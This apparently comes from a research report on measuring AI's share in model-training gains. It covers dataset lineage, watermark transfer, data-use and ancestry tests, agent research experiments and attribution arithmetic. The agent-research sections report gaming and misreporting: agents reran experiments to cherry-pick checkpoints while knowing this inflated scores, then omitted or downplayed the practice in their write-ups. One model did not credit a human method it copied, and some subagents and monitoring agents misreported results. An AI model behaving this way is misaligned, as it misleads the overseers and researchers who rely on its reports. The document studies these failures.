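While ModSleuth starts from finished models, *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) starts from 83 popular datasets for the later stages of training. AI agents read each dataset's documentation, recorded its sources and then investigated those sources, and people reviewed the uncertain cases. The resulting graph had 430 datasets, including the original 83, and 971 links. Mathematics datasets had an average depth of 2.92 steps, compared with 1.05 for general ones, because developers repeatedly refine the same few collections of problems. The longest chain had nine steps.

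Each link also has a label for how one dataset became part of the next. The labels cover rewriting a question, having a stronger model answer it, generating new questions from old ones, combining several sources and copying a source unchanged. These labels are close to what regulators would need to apply an attribution threshold, because rewriting, answering and generating questions usually involve a model and copying doesn't. But if a dataset is described only as "based on" another, the agent guesses from context or defaults to the label for copying, so vague documentation can make AI's role look smaller than it was.

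The same source often reaches a dataset by more than one route. The open-instruct-v1 collection, for example, includes an older dataset both directly and through a second dataset built on it. Li, Shang and colleagues found that 46 percent of the collection's examples were redundant. Anyone adding up AI's contributions along each route would count such material twice.

Test questions also pass from one dataset to another. The training dataset Caco-1.3M contains 38 percent of the questions in Omni-MATH, a test of advanced mathematics. The questions came from upstream datasets that already contained them, and Caco's creators did not explicitly include the test. A model trained on Caco could score higher on Omni-MATH without being better at mathematics. Its measured gain would then overstate the real improvement, even before anyone tried to divide that gain between people and AI.

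### Why every such graph is a lower bound

Most public models can't be traced to a training dataset or an earlier model through their metadata. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, collected the metadata of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025. It listed a training dataset for only 7.1 percent of the models and a starting model for 29.6 percent.

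Those percentages mostly describe models that hardly anyone uses. Fewer than 8 percent of the models on the site had even one "like" from a user. Among the liked models and their ancestors, about 26 percent could be traced to an identifiable dataset, either directly or through an ancestor, which is a higher share than for the site as a whole.

Jewitt and colleagues also tested whether credit is passed on from datasets to models and from models to applications. Common permissive licences require anyone who redistributes a work to keep its copyright notice. Where a dataset had a complete licence and notice, only 16 of 58 links to a model preserved the notice. Where a model had them, 121 of 2,104 links to an application did. It is disputed whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it. The duty is clearer for applications, yet they preserved the notice less often. A voluntary note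 that AI produced some of the data would probably be dropped at least as often, much as disclosure markers disappear from code.

Graphs built from documents can include only what somebody wrote down, so they would miss a private model that a company used to filter its data but never mentioned. They also stop at closed models. ModSleuth can trace DR Tulu's data back to Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, but no further, because Anthropic does not publish enough information. Published data may also change after training. Ai2 removed some documents from the public copy of an Olmo 3 dataset, so the copy no longer exactly matches the data the model was trained on.

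The graphs therefore give a lower bound on the number of links, provided that the recorded links are correct. They are a poor way to compare developers, because a company that publishes everything will appear to depend on far more outside work than one that publishes nothing. Nvidia's 1,023 links may partly reflect unusually thorough documentation.

### Watermarks that pass from teacher to student

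An auditor who can't rely on documents can look for evidence in the model itself. One method depends on a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output. TextSeal, the watermark that Sander and colleagues developed at Meta, builds on an older scheme. In that scheme, a program uses a secret key and the last few tokens to calculate a number R between 0 and 1 for each possible next token. It then selects the token with the highest value of R^(1/p), where p is the probability that the model gives that token. Averaged over keys, each token still appears with probability p, so the watermark doesn't favour any particular word. But the chosen tokens tend to have high values of R.

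Anyone with the key can recalculate R for each token in a text and add up −ln(1 − R). The sum averages 1 per token for ordinary text and more for watermarked text. The signal is weak in predictable passages, because the model has little choice about the next token.

A student that trains on watermarked text picks up a slight preference for the tokens the watermark favors. Sander and colleagues tested this in the distillation experiment described earlier, with three watermarks and an unmarked control. They showed each student its training traces, recorded the token it predicted as most likely at every position, and scored those predictions with the watermark key. All three watermarks had transferred. For TextSeal, the probability of a result that strong without a watermark was about 4 × 10⁻¹¹⁰.

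The signal survived even after Sander and colleagues filtered out more than half of the traces, including those with wrong answers and those for problems the student could already solve. The remaining traces still contained the teacher's exact tokens. Rewriting threatens the signal more than filtering does, because a second model chooses new tokens and breaks up the pattern.

This was also close to the best case for detection. Every trace in the student's additional training was watermarked, and the testers had both the traces and the student's prediction at each position. A commercial model's training data may contain the same traces among trillions of other tokens. Lower concentrations can sometimes be enough. *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports that earlier work on images detected marked data that made up only 1 percent of a training set. The TextSeal experiment covered only one step, from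 one model's output to a student trained on it. If the student wrote data for another model, the preference would probably weaken, but the experiment can't show by how much.

The test also depends on cooperation from the company that holds the key. Some large companies already watermark text, including Google, which uses a scheme called SynthID in Gemini. SynthID was one of the three schemes that transferred to student models. According to *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID. But *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) notes that attackers have removed watermarks and stolen keys. A stolen key would let someone plant a company's watermark in text that its model never wrote.

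Text watermarks can't show that a judge was used to train a model, because a judge contributes only scores. Li, Li and colleagues put the watermark in the scores. Their judge secretly favours one of two equally acceptable habits, such as one style of quotation mark or one way of organizing a calculation. It adds 5 percent of the scoring range if an answer is good enough and has the favoured habit, and subtracts the same amount for the opposite habit. Over many rounds of training, the student model adopts the favoured habits. An auditor can then check whether the judge was used just by questioning the student and comparing its answers with those of models that never trained with the judge.

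At a nominal false-alarm rate of 1 percent, this test flagged all eight marked students and none of 40 held-out comparison models. Zero false alarms in 40 is encouraging, but it is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7 percent. The method works only if the judge's owner adds the mark before training begins.

### Testing whether a model has read a dataset

Statistical tests of data use don't require preparation by the dataset's publisher. They work because a model usually predicts text from its training data slightly better than similar text it has never seen. Niu and colleagues combine several measures of how well the model predicts a suspect document into one score, then compare it with the scores of n similar documents that the model is known not to have trained on. If k of those documents score at least as high as the suspect document, the p-value is (1 + k)/(1 + n).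 With 99 comparison documents, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01.

They also test whole groups of documents by checking whether a group's scores are distributed differently from those of the unseen documents. The table gives their results. In the last column, half of each group had been in the training data, and they set the test to allow 5 percent false alarms.

| Text and training stage | Training documents detected at 1% false alarms | At 5% false alarms | Groups of 30 to 100 documents detected |
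|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers, pretraining | 15.6% | 23.0% | about 75–100% |
| Cosmopedia, ten passes of later training | 15.2% | 39.0% | 97–100% |
| Medical questions and answers, two passes of later training | 53.5% | 82.1% | 100% |

The tests are thus much better at showing that a model trained on part of a collection than which documents it used. That is enough for an auditor tracing inherited gain, who mainly wants to know whether a dataset was involved. Cosmopedia is the most relevant case because a model wrote it, but the student model was trained on each document ten times, and a large pretraining run might use each document only once. The result for scientific papers is probably a better guide to pretraining.

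Filtering weakens the signal by reducing the share of a collection that entered training. When only a tenth of the Cosmopedia documents in a group had been used in training, the test detected between 9 and 26 percent of groups, not far above the false-alarm rate. Larger groups gave better results. These experiments used at most 100 documents, and public datasets have millions, so a real audit could be more powerful. But a very large sample can make a trivial difference in style between the suspect and comparison documents look like evidence of training.

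The hardest requirement may be finding suitable comparison documents. If a developer used all of Cosmopedia, an auditor would need new passages written by the model that produced it, using similar prompts. Poor matches lead to false accusations. In the medical case, using too many long answers for comparison pushed the share of false accusations above the intended 10 percent when only a tenth of a group's records came from the training data. The tests also need the target model's probabilities for each token, a small set of documents already known to have been used or not used and, when testing for data used in later training, access to the model as it was before that training.

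A test of this kind can detect only the text that a model trained on. It could show that SmolLM3 trained on FineMath, but not that Llama's ratings were used to select FineMath's documents. If a model rewrote a dataset's documents, a test that used the originals might not even show that another model trained on the dataset.

### Testing the ancestry of a model

Ancestry tests check whether one model descends from another. Training begins with random weights, so two models that started separately should have similar weights only where their design and training would make them similar. A model that began as a copy keeps traces of the original. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, looked for these traces in all 210 pairs among 21 models with public weights, and correctly identified every related pair. Their method needs both models' weights, so outside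 auditors can't use it on most leading commercial systems. Other tests compare the models' behaviour and need only their answers or token probabilities.

When a model's weights are public, a simpler clue is its configuration file, which lists the settings a program needs to load the model. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models on Hugging Face and found that more than half of the fields for licence and method of reuse were empty. They trained a program to fill the gaps using the names of the settings and the tags on each model's page. This raised the number of chains of models with a method listed at every step from 31,795 to 131,788. The added methods are predictions, and they describe how developers adapted a parent model but don't identify the data used.

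What a model picks up from another model's data can also depend on whether the two are related. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pass behavioural traits to a related model through data that looks unrelated to those traits, such as lists of numbers.

Even a perfect ancestry test would find only a small part of what models contribute to each other. Of the 1,654 links that ModSleuth found upstream of its four releases, only 28 (1.7 percent) concern weights. As Adhikesaven and colleagues point out, filtering, transcription, rewriting and judging leave little or no trace in a model's weights, so auditors still depend mostly on developers to disclose them.

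## AI-found methods in papers and public training recipes

A developer can adopt a method without downloading anything. For example, an engineer might read in a paper that a different schedule shortens training, write twenty lines of code to try it, and keep it if the model improves. The finished weights and training data won't show where the idea came from, so the evidence has to come from the paper and any records its authors kept.

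AI can write the description of a published method, run the experiments behind it, or come up with the idea. Good writing may bring a paper more readers, but it doesn't make the method work better, so only the experiments and the idea can raise another developer's capability. Most measurements detect AI-written text, because papers are public and few researchers publish records of how they did the work.

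### The wording of papers

In October 2025 arXiv, a site where researchers post their papers, stopped accepting unpublished review and position papers in computer science. It cited a flood of AI-generated text but gave no figures. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) estimated the amount. They sampled papers from every month between 2020 and 2025, used a language model to separate reviews from new research, and ran two AI-text detectors on the titles and abstracts.

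One detector, called Alpha, measures how often certain adjectives occur across a large group of papers and calculates the mixture of human and machine writing that would best explain those frequencies. It therefore gives a rate for the group but no result for any single paper. The other, a commercial program called Pangram, assesses each paper separately.

| Computer science papers with AI-generated text | Alpha, 2023 | Alpha, 2025 | Pangram, 2023 | Pangram, 2025 |
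|---|---|---|---|---|
| New research | 6.2% | 18.9% | 2.7% | 23.3% |
| Reviews, surveys and position papers | 12.9% | 28.2% | 7.4% | 43.3% |

New methods appear mostly in the papers in the first row. Both detectors show a steep rise there, but the size of the rise differs between them, and Alpha's figure for 2023 is more than twice Pangram's.

Part of the disagreement comes from false alarms. On papers from 2020 to 2022, nearly all of them older than ChatGPT, Pangram flagged nothing, while Alpha put the machine-written share at 1.9 percent for new research and 13.1 percent for reviews. The Alpha figures in the table are already corrected for this. If a detector flags a fraction a of all papers, wrongly flags a fraction f of human papers and misses a fraction m of machine-written ones, the true machine-written share is (a − f) / (1 − f − m). For example, if a detector flags 20 percent of all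 papers, wrongly flags 2 percent of human papers and misses no machine-written ones, the true share is about 18.4 percent. The correction works only if people still use those adjectives as often as they did before 2023, and people who read a lot of machine-written text may not.

The detectors also respond differently to new models. Alpha relies on words typical of the models its designers calibrated it on, and human editing can remove those words. That could be why Alpha gave the higher figure for new research in 2023 and the lower one in 2025, although Elazar and Antoniak did not test this.

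A third estimate uses the full text of papers. The researchers ran Pangram on 430 papers whose abstracts it had flagged, and it flagged only 57.9 percent of them again. This lowers the 2025 rate for new research from 23.3 to about 16 percent. Many authors evidently use AI for the abstract and write most of the paper themselves. But the check left out papers whose abstracts Pangram had not flagged, so it would miss any of those that were machine-written.

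None of these figures distinguishes a paper that AI wrote from one in which AI only corrected the English, as Elazar and Antoniak acknowledge. They are even less informative about AI's role in the research. Suppose one researcher spends a year inventing a training method by hand and has a chatbot polish the abstract, while another has an agent find a method overnight and describes it in their own words. An attribution threshold based on a detector would count the first paper and miss the second, even though AI found only the second method. The rates are decent evidence that many researchers use AI tools while they work, but poor evidence of how much the tools contribute to methods.

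### Giving agents an open research question

A more direct approach is to give an AI system a research problem and see whether it finds a useful method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a technique for post-training, the later stages of training. Their techniques would be compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access.

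On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement. Its method slowed training, and when Owen and Bye compared results after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models nevertheless wrote up their work as a success. Training results vary by chance, so repeating a useless method and keeping the best run makes the method look better than it is. If results follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Both models repeated runs and kept the best one, and their transcripts show they recognized that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its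 write-up, and Sol left its own out.

Newer models came out before Epoch AI finished. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the best score, but its training data probably included the SDPO paper, and its method was a partial copy of SDPO. Astra's write-up of the method didn't mention SDPO. If a company published that write-up, an auditor who relied on it would credit AI with an idea that came from people. The opposite error occurs when people leave out the AI that helped them.

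Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the SDPO paper, and it still scored below the original. Implementing a published method is hard enough that readers do not get its full gain from the paper alone.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested broader questions. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished conference papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate allowance of computing power. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, graded the agents' papers from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

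The agents did the engineering well. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished papers without human help. But they were bad at choosing what to do next. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticized a draft, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

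The overstatement here differed from the kind Owen and Bye found. Kirgis and colleagues looked for faked or hidden results and found none in the final papers. Subagents had misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five. The error was in the reasoning. When studying how to detect that a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike what it expects, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this "a huge leap".

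Two questions and one method are far too few to say how often agents fail at open research. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers in mind. Fable 5's poor result at Epoch AI may understate what the model can do, because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, according to Kirgis and colleagues. Still, the two studies used different questions and judges, and both found that agents were much better at running experiments than at finding a new method. On this evidence, an AI contribution to a published method in mid-2026 was more likely to be the experiments than the idea.

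### What a false claim costs

A published method that doesn't work uses up computing time at every laboratory that tests it. Suppose that a test takes 3,000 GPU-hours, the budget Epoch AI gave each agent, and that a fraction p of published methods work. A laboratory then uses an average of 3,000/p GPU-hours for each working method it finds. That is 15,000 GPU-hours if one method in five works, and 60,000 if one in twenty does. Ten laboratories that test the same papers separately use ten times as much in total. Agents that write convincing papers cheaply could therefore slow a field down, even while they add to its publications.

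A false negative is harder to notice. A laboratory that wrongly reads that no signal inside the model can detect unusual data may never look for one, so there would be no record of the method it missed.

A count of AI-made papers therefore has the same flaw as a count of commits, because a false claim raises it as much as a working method does. Counting only methods that other people have reproduced would avoid this, but it would delay the count until they had done so.

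### The NanoGPT speed records

People routinely reproduce results in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants start from the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 design by OpenAI with 124 million weights. They have to reach a fixed prediction error on public web text using eight Nvidia H100 chips. Each record is a new version of the training code, published with its changes and usually an explanation. The code is a *training recipe*, the complete set of choices used to turn data into a model, and anyone can copy it.

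In April 2026, METR published a classification of all 77 records that 36 contributors had set since May 2024. Together, these records had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a speedup of about 31 times. A METR researcher reviewed the changes with Claude Code's help and recorded how deep each idea was and where it came from.

Most of the speed-up came from ideas that originated outside the contest. Ideas that contestants took directly from papers and libraries made training 6.7 times faster, ideas they adapted from elsewhere made it another 3.0 times faster, and ideas they invented another 1.6 times. Multiplying these factors gives roughly the total speed-up of 31 times.

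Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent, each together with a human:

- Hiverge changed how the work is spread across the chips and adjusted some of the connections between the model's layers.
- Locus, from the company Intology, merged several steps of the error calculation into one routine.
- Aster improved the way a routine reads and writes memory.
- Station, from Dualverse AI, changed the learning schedule and added a stage of training on short texts. It also found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

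METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, and found that each imported or adapted an existing idea. But it rated many recent human records the same way, and four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. Depth is also a poor guide to value. One human record did little more than switch to a newly released library routine, which made training 30 percent faster.

The count of four is a minimum, like a count of marked commits, because it covers only records whose official entry names an AI system. For those records, nobody outside the teams knows how much the human partner directed the agent, how many attempts failed first, or how much computing the work took.

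### Agents that run the search themselves

Later experiments in 2026 involved humans less, and much more of the process was published. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex worked on a different track of the same contest. This track fixes the model and the data. Contestants may change only the *optimizer* (the rule that turns errors into changes of the weights) and a few related settings. The winner is whoever reaches the target in the fewest updates, or steps. The agents made about 10,000 training runs. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with the human record of 2,990.

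That is an improvement of 2 percent, and the ideas behind it were largely human. The agents could read other contestants' public pull requests, and a central part of the winning recipe, an optimizer variant called Contra-Muon, came from a contributor with the account name nilin. Claude found it only because Prime Intellect restarted the agent after it had stopped working, and the agent then checked for new pull requests. In a separate phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline. Because agents ran nearly all of the experiments for the record, labeling it as either human or AI would be inaccurate.

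The agents' notes were unreliable about who had done what. A monitoring agent running Claude reported Codex's best result as 3,027 steps, missing a run at 2,949 because Codex hadn't committed it. Claude also wrongly reported that Codex had not repeated its experiments with different random starting values. The human team used the raw logs to correct both errors. An auditor using an agent's project records would need those logs as well.

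Stronger models have since gone further. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* is a leaderboard that covered 153 autonomous runs by August 2026. Its baseline is 3,290 steps, and it gives 2,600 as the human mark. Fable 5 got down to 3,010 steps within a day and to 2,726 by the end of its almost nine-day run, closing 82 percent of the gap between the baseline and the human mark. Opus 5 came next, closing 54 percent.

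GPT-5.5 appears in both experiments. In May, when it could build on human records and Claude's earlier work, it reached 2,950 steps. On the leaderboard it reached only 3,234. Its leaderboard run lasted just over a day, which may explain part of the difference, but access to other people's results probably explains much of it.

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, ran a simpler version of the same process on nanochat, his public recipe for training a small chat model. His agent, autoresearch, changes the training code, trains briefly, and keeps the change if the score improves. It made about 700 trials and kept about 20 changes, which together cut training time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11 percent. If the 20 changes contributed equally, each saved a little under 0.6 percent. Few people would spend a day looking for a gain that small, but an agent can run hundreds of trials to find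 such gains. Karpathy supplied the starting recipe, the goal and the scoring method, and the agent chose what to try. This is one of the clearest public cases of AI supplying the experiments, and at least the small ideas, in a recipe that others can download.

To judge how much such gains are worth, METR compared the cost of agents and people. In July 2026, it estimated from interviews with two frequent contributors that making the NanoGPT recipe 1 percent faster takes about 16 hours of skilled work, which it valued at about $2,500. It then spent more than $10,000 on runs in which agents tried to improve the 78th record. METR found that an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement at a budget between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model. Below that budget, the agent is cheaper. At METR's rate, $3,000 buys a speed-up of only 1.2 percent.

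The runs also showed that agents' results need careful checking. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but all of it disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains, though smaller than the raw scores suggested. METR thought only about 70 percent of the best models' changes met the contest maintainer's standards for merging.

In a laboratory, AI agents usually work with people rather than alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular task. METR randomly assigned each person either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone had an AI model, the result measures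 only the advantage of the newer model over the older one. The pace of people without AI, which is the baseline for an attribution threshold, remains unknown.

### How Muon reached large models

The optimizer Muon, developed by humans, has a well-documented path from a public recipe into a leading model. An AI-found method could take the same route, though none is well documented as having done so. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a LessWrong post, Muon came out of original research in the NanoGPT code in October 2024. It cut training time in the NanoGPT contest by 21 percent, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes.

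Most of a language model's weights are arranged in matrices, or rectangular tables of numbers. After each batch of text, training produces a matrix of proposed changes for each weight matrix. A few directions usually dominate the proposed changes, so an ordinary optimizer changes the weights a lot in those directions and barely at all in others. Muon makes the changes similar in size across directions. If M is the matrix of proposed changes, it can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V describe directions and Σ contains the strength of each one. Muon replaces M with something close to UVᵀ, in which every direction has a strength of about 1.

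Calculating U and V exactly at every step would take too long, so Muon uses a shortcut, the Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only multiplication and addition. In its simplest form, the iteration scales M down and then repeatedly replaces it with 1.5M − 0.5MMᵀM. This doesn't change the directions, but it turns each strength s into 1.5s − 0.5s³. A strength of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98, while a strength of 1 stays at 1. Muon uses a faster variant of this formula.

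METR notes that Muon was later used to train two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Kimi K2, made by Moonshot AI, has about a trillion weights, roughly 8,000 times as many as the model in the contest. Moonshot added a safeguard to Muon against values that grow out of control in very large models, so part of Kimi K2's gain from its optimizer came from Moonshot's own work.

If an agent had invented Muon, the original pull request might have named the agent, as four of the speed records do. Later developers would probably have cited only "Muon", much as the later llama.cpp change cited R1's work only by number. Muon reached Moonshot's finished model in two steps, first from the contest to Moonshot's training code and then from that code to the model. Outsiders can trace these steps only because Moonshot published its choice of optimizer.

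### Which small gains hold at large scale

Muon is an exception among the 77 records. The contest's model trains in less than two minutes, and a change that helps it may not help a model with hundreds of billions of weights and a different design. METR cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the largest efficiency gains came from innovations that help more as models grow, such as the transformer.

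The benefit of a change to a training method can differ greatly between small and large scales. In many experiments, the part of a model's prediction error that training can remove falls roughly as A × (C/C₀)⁻ᵇ, where C is the computing power used for training, C₀ is the amount used in a small test, and A and b are constants. A change that lowers A saves the same percentage of computing power at every scale. A change that raises b by 5 percent saves nothing at C₀, but nearly halves the computing power needed at a million times C₀. In a contest held at the small scale, that change would look useless, while a trick that suits only small models would look useful even if its saving vanished long before C reached the level of a commercial model.

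The type of change gives some indication of which case applies. A learning schedule that an agent has tuned for a two-minute run will probably need retuning for a two-month run. Faster memory access helps any laboratory that uses the same chips for the same kind of calculation, whatever the size of its model. Station's bug fix helps only those who copied the bug. An optimizer changes how learning proceeds, so it is more likely to carry over, though variants that an agent has selected over thousands of runs on one small model may fit the quirks of that model. The four records that name an AI agent are mostly tuning and faster routines, and their direct effect on large models is probably small.

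Developers can find out only by testing at larger sizes, usually in several steps. METR points out that the value of a pretraining method for a leading model may not be clear until someone has spent millions of dollars on computing power. The few developers who can afford these tests decide which AI-found methods reach large models. They seldom publish their test results, which are the best evidence of how much each method contributed.

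## Calculating the AI share of a gain that passed through several organizations

If a developer published its large-scale tests, outsiders would know how much each dataset, library and method had improved its model. They could still disagree about the AI share of the improvement, because it depends on which contributions count and on what people would have achieved without AI.

### One model, three answers

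Birch, an invented laboratory, has raised its training efficiency 1.91-fold in a year, so it can match last year's model with about 52 percent of the computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report a 700-fold rise in efficiency between 2019 and 2026 for models as good as GPT-2. Birch's gain has five sources:

| Source | Efficiency multiplied by | Natural logarithm | Share of the gain |
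|---|---|---|---|
| Human work inside Birch | 1.25 | 0.223 | 34.4% |
| AI help inside Birch | 1.10 | 0.095 | 14.7% |
| A public library, half of whose gain comes from AI-written changes | 1.12 | 0.113 | 17.5% |
| An AI-generated public dataset | 1.15 | 0.140 | 21.6% |
| A human idea from a paper that AI drafted | 1.08 | 0.077 | 11.9% |
| Total | 1.91 | 0.649 | 100% |

The percentage gains add up to only 70 (25 + 10 + 12 + 15 + 8), but efficiency rose by 91 percent because the improvements multiply. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so each source's share is the logarithm of its improvement factor (1.25 for a 25 percent gain) divided by the logarithm of the total factor (1.91), regardless of the order in which the improvements were made.

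If only AI help inside Birch counts, the AI share is about 15 percent. Adding half of the library's gain and all of the dataset's raises it to 45 percent (14.7 + 8.7 + 21.6). If the drafted paper counts too, the share is 57 percent. Birch would stay within a 25 percent limit under the first count but exceed it under the other two. It would exceed a 50 percent limit only under the third.

The third count is hard to defend, because AI only drafted the paper. The real choice is between 15 and 45 percent.

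Even the narrow count is ambiguous. The 15 percent figure divides the gain from internal AI help by Birch's whole gain. If the rule ignores inherited gain altogether, the divisor should be the internal gain alone, which makes AI's share 0.095 / 0.318, or 30 percent. Birch would then exceed a 25 percent limit under the rule that was supposed to be lenient, so a rule has to define the total as well as the AI part.

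All of these figures depend on the five improvements working independently. If the dataset helped only in combination with the new library, there would be no clear way to divide their joint gain.

### Following the gain through a chain

Birch's dataset may depend on other artifacts, which depend on others in turn. Supply chains pose the same bookkeeping problem. A car contains steel, and making the steel took electricity, so a full count of the car's emissions has to include some from a power station. Economists handle this with input-output analysis. *Estimating Carbon Footprints with Input-Output Models* (Matthews, Weber and Hendrickson, 2008) gives the central equation as x = (I + A + A·A + …)y = (I − A)⁻¹y. Here y is the desired output, A lists what each industry needs from the others, and x is everything the economy has to produce. The first term in the series is the product itself,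 the second is what direct suppliers provide, the third is what their suppliers provide, and so on.

A similar equation works for AI shares:

t = (I − W)⁻¹d

- d lists each artifact's direct AI share, the part of its gain that comes from AI work by the organization that made it.
- W is a table of inherited shares. The entry in row i and column j is the part of artifact i's gain that comes directly from artifact j.
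- t lists the total AI shares, which are the unknowns.
- I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The equation is a compact form of t = d + Wt. An artifact's total AI share is its direct share plus an amount from each artifact it builds on. That amount is the fraction it takes from the earlier artifact times the earlier artifact's total AI share.

Take a model with two artifacts behind it:

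| Artifact | Direct AI share | Taken from the dataset | Taken from the library | Direct human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 5% | none | none | 95% |
| Dataset | 50% | none | 20% | 30% |
| Model | 10% | 30% | 20% | 40% |

The library uses nothing from the others, so its total is 0.05. The dataset's total is 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.51. The model's total is 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.51 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.263, or 26.3 percent. The same calculation with the human shares gives 73.7 percent, so the two add up to the whole gain.

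The library contributes to the model by two routes, directly (0.20) and through the dataset (0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06). The equation includes both without double counting if the 20 percent in the model's row excludes whatever came through the dataset. Cunningham and colleagues use the same arithmetic to calculate how strongly one part of the AI research process affects another: they multiply the strengths of the links along each route, then add the products.

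The table has no row for the model that wrote the dataset, because the dataset's direct AI share already includes that model's work. An auditor who also listed the model as an upstream artifact would count its work twice. As a result, the equation treats what the model writes as AI work, even though people did much of the work behind any such model.

### Where the inherited shares would come from

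The arithmetic is easy, but nobody has the numbers for W. A developer could fill in its own model's row by training with and without each artifact, as Birch did. It can't easily fill in the dataset's row, because only the dataset's makers know what they tried and what each library contributed. The shares also differ between developers. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining methods have improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. The same artifact may therefore need a different weight at each scale.

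Economists often estimate an input's importance from what companies spend on it, because a company that keeps its costs as low as possible will spend on each input in proportion to how strongly that input affects output. Cunningham and colleagues use this principle for researchers and computing power. It fails for the research commons, because a free library would get a weight of zero however much it improved the model.

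Even where prices exist, the data have large gaps. Liddell, Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *A physically extended EEIO framework for material efficiency assessment*, wanted to add physical quantities to the official US input-output tables, which are in dollars. They found good production data for only 48 of 263 goods-producing industries. When they estimated tonnages for two groups of products by two independent methods, the results differed by 17 to 167 percent. The US tables are built from decades of official statistics, and nothing comparable exists for shared machine learning research.

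The closest working attempt to weight a software graph comes from the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Gitcoin's *Deep Funding (AI-PGF)* (2026) describes a scheme for dividing money among the free projects that Ethereum depends on. AI models propose how much credit each project owes to its dependencies, and human jurors check a random sample. In *Verdict*, an app that collects their judgments, jurors also estimate a project's "originality", the share of its value that should stay with the project instead of passing to its dependencies. The rest is divided among the dependencies using weights that add up to 1. Multiplying each weight by one minus the originality gives the entries of W.

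People found these judgments difficult. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, a post by the app's developer, reports that jurors in the first trial disagreed 40 percent of the time about which of two projects was more valuable. They also exaggerated differences. The median juror judged one project to be five times as valuable as the other, but the set of values that best fitted all the answers implied a median ratio of 1.8.

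The developer had an AI agent search each project's code to find which of its listed dependencies it meaningfully used. This cut the total from 13,099 to 5,314 and cost $10 to $15. (The post describes this as removing 79 percent, but its counts give a reduction of 59 percent.) A model then compared pairs of dependencies on criteria such as how hard each would be to replace, to produce suggested weights. Several maintainers reported that the AI had found the three to five most important dependencies in nearly every case, and they corrected perhaps four to seven entries each.

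This is promising for finding the important links but less so for measuring them. The maintainers saw the AI's weights before giving their own, so their agreement is weak evidence that the weights are right. Small errors also matter near a limit. If the dataset's weight in the three-artifact case were 20 percent instead of 30, with human work making up the difference, the model's AI share would fall from 26.3 to 21.2 percent. If the weight were 40 percent, the share would rise to 31.4 percent. A regulator with a 25 percent limit would need weights with smaller errors than these, and jurors who disagree about the ranking two times in five are unlikely to be that accurate.

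### Stopping the count early

The series form of the equation shows how much of the AI share a rule misses if it stops following links after a set number of hops. The three-artifact model has an AI share of 10 percent if no links are followed. The first hop adds 16 percentage points, and the second adds the last 0.3, from the small amount of AI work in the library that reaches the model through the dataset. A one-hop rule would therefore miss only 0.3 points in this example.

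A cut-off after n hops would work badly where the AI work is further upstream. If at most a fraction w of each artifact's gain comes from other artifacts, the cut-off leaves out at most wⁿ⁺¹ of the gain. For w = 0.5, a two-hop cut-off can leave out up to 12.5 percent. For w = 0.8, which is plausible for a project that mostly repackages other people's data, it can leave out up to 51 percent.

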